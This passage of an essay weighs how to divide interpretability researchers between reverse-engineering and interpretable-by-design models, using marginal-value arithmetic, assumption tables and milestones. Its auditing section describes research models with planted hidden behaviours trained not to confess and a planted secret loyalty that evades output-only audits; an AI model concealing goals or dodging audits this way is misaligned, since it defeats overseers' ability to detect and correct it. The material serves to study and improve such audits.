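In a post for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that this is roughly how returns behave in fields with many dissimilar problems, where people take the easiest opportunities first. One of his examples is medicine, where new US drug approvals have followed a roughly straight line over time while the resources behind them grew exponentially.

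The split is best when one more person would add the same value on either route. McAleese's count of 118 people in reverse-engineering and 4 in interpretable design would meet that condition only if reverse-engineering's *V* were about 30 times that of interpretable design. If it is only 10 times as large, one more person would add 10 ÷ 118, or 0.08, in reverse-engineering and 1 ÷ 4, or 0.25, in interpretable design. The best split of the same 122 people would then be about 111 to 11.

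The figure of 30 is approximate, even if the head count is exact. Cotton-Barratt warns that the rule breaks down at the very start and end of a field, and cites a study in which young fields followed something closer to a square root. If both routes followed a square root, a split of 118 to 4 would be right with a *V* only about five times as large.

An area can also be short of people for good reason. The forum post *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that a shortage is a weak sign of opportunity when everyone else is well informed and fairly rational and has similar values.

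But well-informed researchers can still crowd onto the same problem. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) shows this with a model of two researchers and two problems. Suppose the problems are worth 1.5 and 1, and either has a 50% chance of being solved if one researcher works on it and a 75% chance if both do. The expected total is 1.25 if they split up and 1.125 if both take the more valuable problem. Yet a researcher who expects to share the reward equally gets 0.56 from joining the more valuable problem and 0.5 from taking the other, so both choose the more valuable one. This incentive is probably weaker in interpretability, where groups share tools and one group's success helps the rest.

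### Two sets of assumptions

*V* is easier to argue about in three parts: the chance that a route produces explanations people can rely on, the chance that developers adopt them, and the benefit if they do. The table uses two sets of numbers. The adoption figures for interpretable design are the previous section's estimates: about 5% for a design that noticeably reduces performance, and 25% for a small module that someone has shown to work in a large model. The other numbers are illustrative. The benefit of interpretable design is set at twice that of reverse-engineering because a clean audit of an interpretable design would be more reassuring.

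| | Sceptical of design: reverse-engineering | Sceptical of design: interpretable design | Hopeful about design: reverse-engineering | Hopeful about design: interpretable design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 30% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of adoption | 90% | 5% | 90% | 25% |
| Benefit | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| *V* | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Best split of 122 people | 118 | 4 | 78 | 44 |

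Both sets seem defensible, but they lead to different conclusions about 40 careers. Adoption accounts for most of the difference, since it alone changes *V* by a factor of five.

The sceptical set also leaves out what researchers learn from a design that nobody adopts, as they did from SoLU. If this knowledge is worth 0.2 whenever a design succeeds technically, the *V* of interpretable design rises from 0.01 to 0.03, and the best split becomes about 110 to 12. So anyone who thinks the present split is right has to believe both that developers will almost certainly reject these designs and that researchers will learn very little from the rejected ones.

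### Minimum scale and the cost of switching

In the model, even the first few people on a route achieve something, which may be false for work that needs pretraining. Suppose interpretable design yields nothing until 20 people work on it. With the hopeful numbers, moving 10 people from reverse-engineering would be a pure loss, because the design route would still have only 14. Moving 40 would gain about 0.079 and lose 0.075, so the move would be barely worth making. If the minimum were 25 people, moving 40 wouldn't be worth it.

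Money probably sets the minimum size of a useful shift, since a test with a tenth of a frontier run's compute would cost $14 million to $21 million. A funder with $15 million would do better to pay for one such test than to divide the money into small grants. One extra researcher could still do useful work, such as trying to add a concept layer to an existing open model, which needs only about $1,000 of compute.

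It also costs money to move researchers between subjects. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates how much, using data from the US National Institutes of Health. Even a small change of topic required a substantial amount, though the targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may have more than made up for the extra cost.

Suppose a reverse-engineer has five years to contribute and would have to spend one of them retraining to build interpretable networks. Switching is worthwhile only if an additional researcher would contribute at least 1.25 times as much per year there. Under the sceptical estimates the advantage is 1.09 times, so she should stay. Under the hopeful ones it is about 16 times, so the lost year hardly matters. Students who haven't specialised yet have much less to lose, so a modest change in the evidence should affect their choices before those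 of established researchers.

### Audits that need a model's internals

The most valuable result for reverse-engineering would be an audit that finds a flaw nobody can find from the model's outputs. To look for such a result, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation, in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it.

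The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58% with the best extra tool, which had another model write varied passages for the target to continue. This tool worked without reading or changing the target's internals. Tools that read or changed activations helped on some models that had learned their behaviour from documents, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations, and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on either kind.

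That is a poor result for reverse-engineering, but part of the problem was the agent. Some tools produced good evidence that the agent ignored, couldn't separate from noise or failed to turn into a guess. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, as the agent, and a stronger one or a person might have done better.

Results like these also depend on how researchers plant the flaw. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that audits based only on outputs succeeded far more often when a model readily put its planted bias into words, with a correlation of 0.79. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that a tool's success on planted behaviours may not carry over to ones that arise naturally. A convincing audit would therefore have to cover flaws planted in several ways.

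Good candidates for the hard cases already exist. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models with a planted loyalty to a particular party. Five output-only techniques detected the loyalty 0% of the time, even when the auditors knew what would trigger it but not whom it served. If a tool that reads internals found that loyalty, it would be hard to argue that output-only methods are enough.

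The hidden goal in Anthropic's earlier exercise is a less clean test than it once seemed. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that models give to possible next words. On an open copy of the exercise, this method surfaced words connected to at least a third of the 52 planted biases, including "chocolate" for the belief that reward models prefer recipes containing it. Anthropic tested its description tool on the same kind of goal, in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The two results measure different things, but an auditor who can compare a model's outputs before and after training may not need to read its activations.

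### Milestones

The thresholds below are judgements about what would be hard to explain away.

| Result | Threshold | Status in late 2026 | Effect on effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit that needs internals | Blind auditors find half of the flaws in 20 models, planted in several ways, where output-only methods find under 10% | Partly met for one planted goal, at 12–15% against under 3% | Towards reverse-engineering |
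| Trustworthy clean audit | 90% of planted flaws found, with under 5% false alarms | Far off; the best tool in AuditBench reached 58% and used only outputs | Towards whichever method achieves it |
| Interpretable model matches a peer | At 8 billion parameters, needs at most 10% more compute than a twin without the readable part | No twin of Steerling-8B to compare it with | Towards interpretable design |
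| Independent replication of the scaling result | An outside group trains both kinds of model over a 100-fold range of compute and finds no growing penalty | Rests on Guide Labs' own study | Towards interpretable design |
| Fairer explanations contest | Built-in explanations predict the effects of changes better than the best recovered ones, on twin models | Not run | Towards whichever wins |
| Conversion of a finished model | A concept layer added with under 1% of the original compute works as well as one trained from the start | Untested | Towards interpretable design |
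| Adoption | One frontier developer releases a model whose readable part lies on the path of the computation | Guide Labs has announced none | Strongly towards interpretable design |
| Readability fades with size | The share of accurate concept labels falls by a quarter over a 100-fold increase in compute | Happened to SoLU's gains; Guide Labs reports the opposite for its own models | Away from that design |

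Outsiders have begun to work with Steerling-8B, but their work doesn't meet the replication threshold. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls it the largest publicly available interpretable-by-design language model and reduces its essential operations to about 30 lines of code. That helps anyone rebuilding the architecture, but the labelled data and training runs are the expensive part. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested the released model alongside Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. According to its title, mechanistic methods couldn't correct errors despite "near-perfect internal representations". This is a warning for both routes, because a readable concept is of limited use if changing it doesn't fix the mistake.

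Some milestones would move more people than others. Under the sceptical assumptions, the best number of people in interpretable design is about four. If a great success in auditing doubled reverse-engineering's chance of success, that number would fall to about two. If a frontier developer's interest instead raised the chance of adoption from 5% to 25%, it would rise to about 19. With so few people in interpretable design to begin with, good news about reverse-engineering can move hardly any of them, so the results most worth seeking are the ones that test interpretable design.

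Funders and researchers have said some of what would persuade them, mostly without giving numbers. Open Philanthropy hoped, but did not require, that applicants would analyse how much harder it is to reach frontier capabilities with a new architecture. It suggested judging progress by whether the new model improves some practical use of interpretability. Google DeepMind's interpretability team saw no sign that interpretable designs would become cheap enough, but it would presumably have to reconsider if the twin experiment went well.

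Nanda has given up on complete reverse-engineering and is now impressed when interpretability beats other methods at real tasks. One example he gave 80,000 Hours is Anthropic's planted-fault exercise, in which one team with a sparse autoencoder won so quickly that its member in New York finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast started work.

### If very capable systems arrive soon

Amodei expected extremely capable systems in 2026 or 2027, while other forecasters still put them decades away. The timing matters because a new architecture takes years to prove and then can't be used until a developer trains a model with it, whereas a tool for existing models can be useful within months.

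A 50% chance that such systems arrive before any interpretable design is ready would halve the *V* of interpretable design. Under the hopeful assumptions, the best number of people working on it would then fall from 44 to about 27, still far more than the present four. The chance would have to be about 94% to justify the present split. Under the sceptical assumptions, even a modest chance of early arrival would make four people too many.

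Among reverse-engineering methods, short timelines most clearly favour probes and other simple tools that already work. Amodei's full scan would come too late. When 80,000 Hours asked Nanda to imagine artificial general intelligence arriving around 2030, he said interpretability would help most with testing models, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents. He stressed that monitoring must be cheap, so that it doesn't, for example, double what Google spends on running Gemini.

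An advocate of interpretable design could reply that developers train new models often, so the next one might include a small concept layer. This is possible, but it assumes that the developer already trusts the evidence. If timelines are long, developers might replace the transformer altogether, which could make irrelevant both the circuits catalogued in today's models and a concept layer designed for those models.

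Cotton-Barratt points out that research nobody does now will probably get done later, so extra effort now mostly makes results arrive sooner. The technical safety workforce has grown by about 21% a year. If both routes grew at that rate, adding a year's growth early would take about 25 more people in reverse-engineering but about one in interpretable design. That is a strong reason to join the smaller route, provided its results would arrive in time to matter.

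### If AI systems do the research

Reverse-engineering consists largely of small experiments on trained models, which suits AI agents well. *MechRL* (2026) trained one agent to find circuits for twelve behaviours, and the agent could then find circuits for others without a new search for each.

Explaining what the parts of a circuit do is harder. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 84 circuits from small networks trained to follow known programs, such as counting or sorting. The agents had to propose what each part did, test that idea with an experiment, and try again if it was wrong. The best models put 79% of the parts in the right category and correctly described 83% of the overall tasks.

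These circuits were easy by the standards of real models, averaging about two parts each, and the agents didn't have to find them. The best score for detailed descriptions was still 0.59 out of 1. The stronger models usually had sensible ideas but made mistakes when testing them. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but only 52% of its code ran without an error. On an arithmetic circuit from Llama 3 8B, an ordinary model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained eight of ten parts.

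Agreement with human experts is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an agent explain circuits from six published analyses, including the one for Mary and John, and it seemed competitive with the original researchers. But the model behind the agent showed signs of having memorised at least one answer, and a simpler system that saw a fixed set of results and could not run its own experiments did about as well.

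The human answers were sometimes wrong too. Researchers had labelled one attention head as attending to the previous word, but it attended most to that word in only 42% of the 150 examples that Haklay and colleagues checked.

Automation clearly increases the output of reverse-engineering, but it is less clear that it strengthens the case for hiring more people to do it. If agents did the work of ten times the present staff, the next person hired there would be worth a tenth as much under the simple model. Justifying the present split would then require a *V* for reverse-engineering nearly 300 times that of interpretable design. If agents instead produce thousands of explanations that only people can check, a skilled reverse-engineer becomes more valuable. The 2026 results suggest that checking is the bottleneck, at least for now.

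Agents can also help build interpretable models by labelling text and writing training code, but however quickly they work, the training run still costs money. A design team with good agents might need fewer people and would want to spend the savings on chips.

Khan and colleagues could grade their agents' answers only because they knew what the networks computed. More realistic models with known workings would test automated interpreters better. Building them combines both kinds of research and could use a few more people, whichever approach turns out to be better. These models would need to be much closer to ordinary language models than the present ones are, since an agent that can explain a two-part counting circuit may fail to explain a frontier model.
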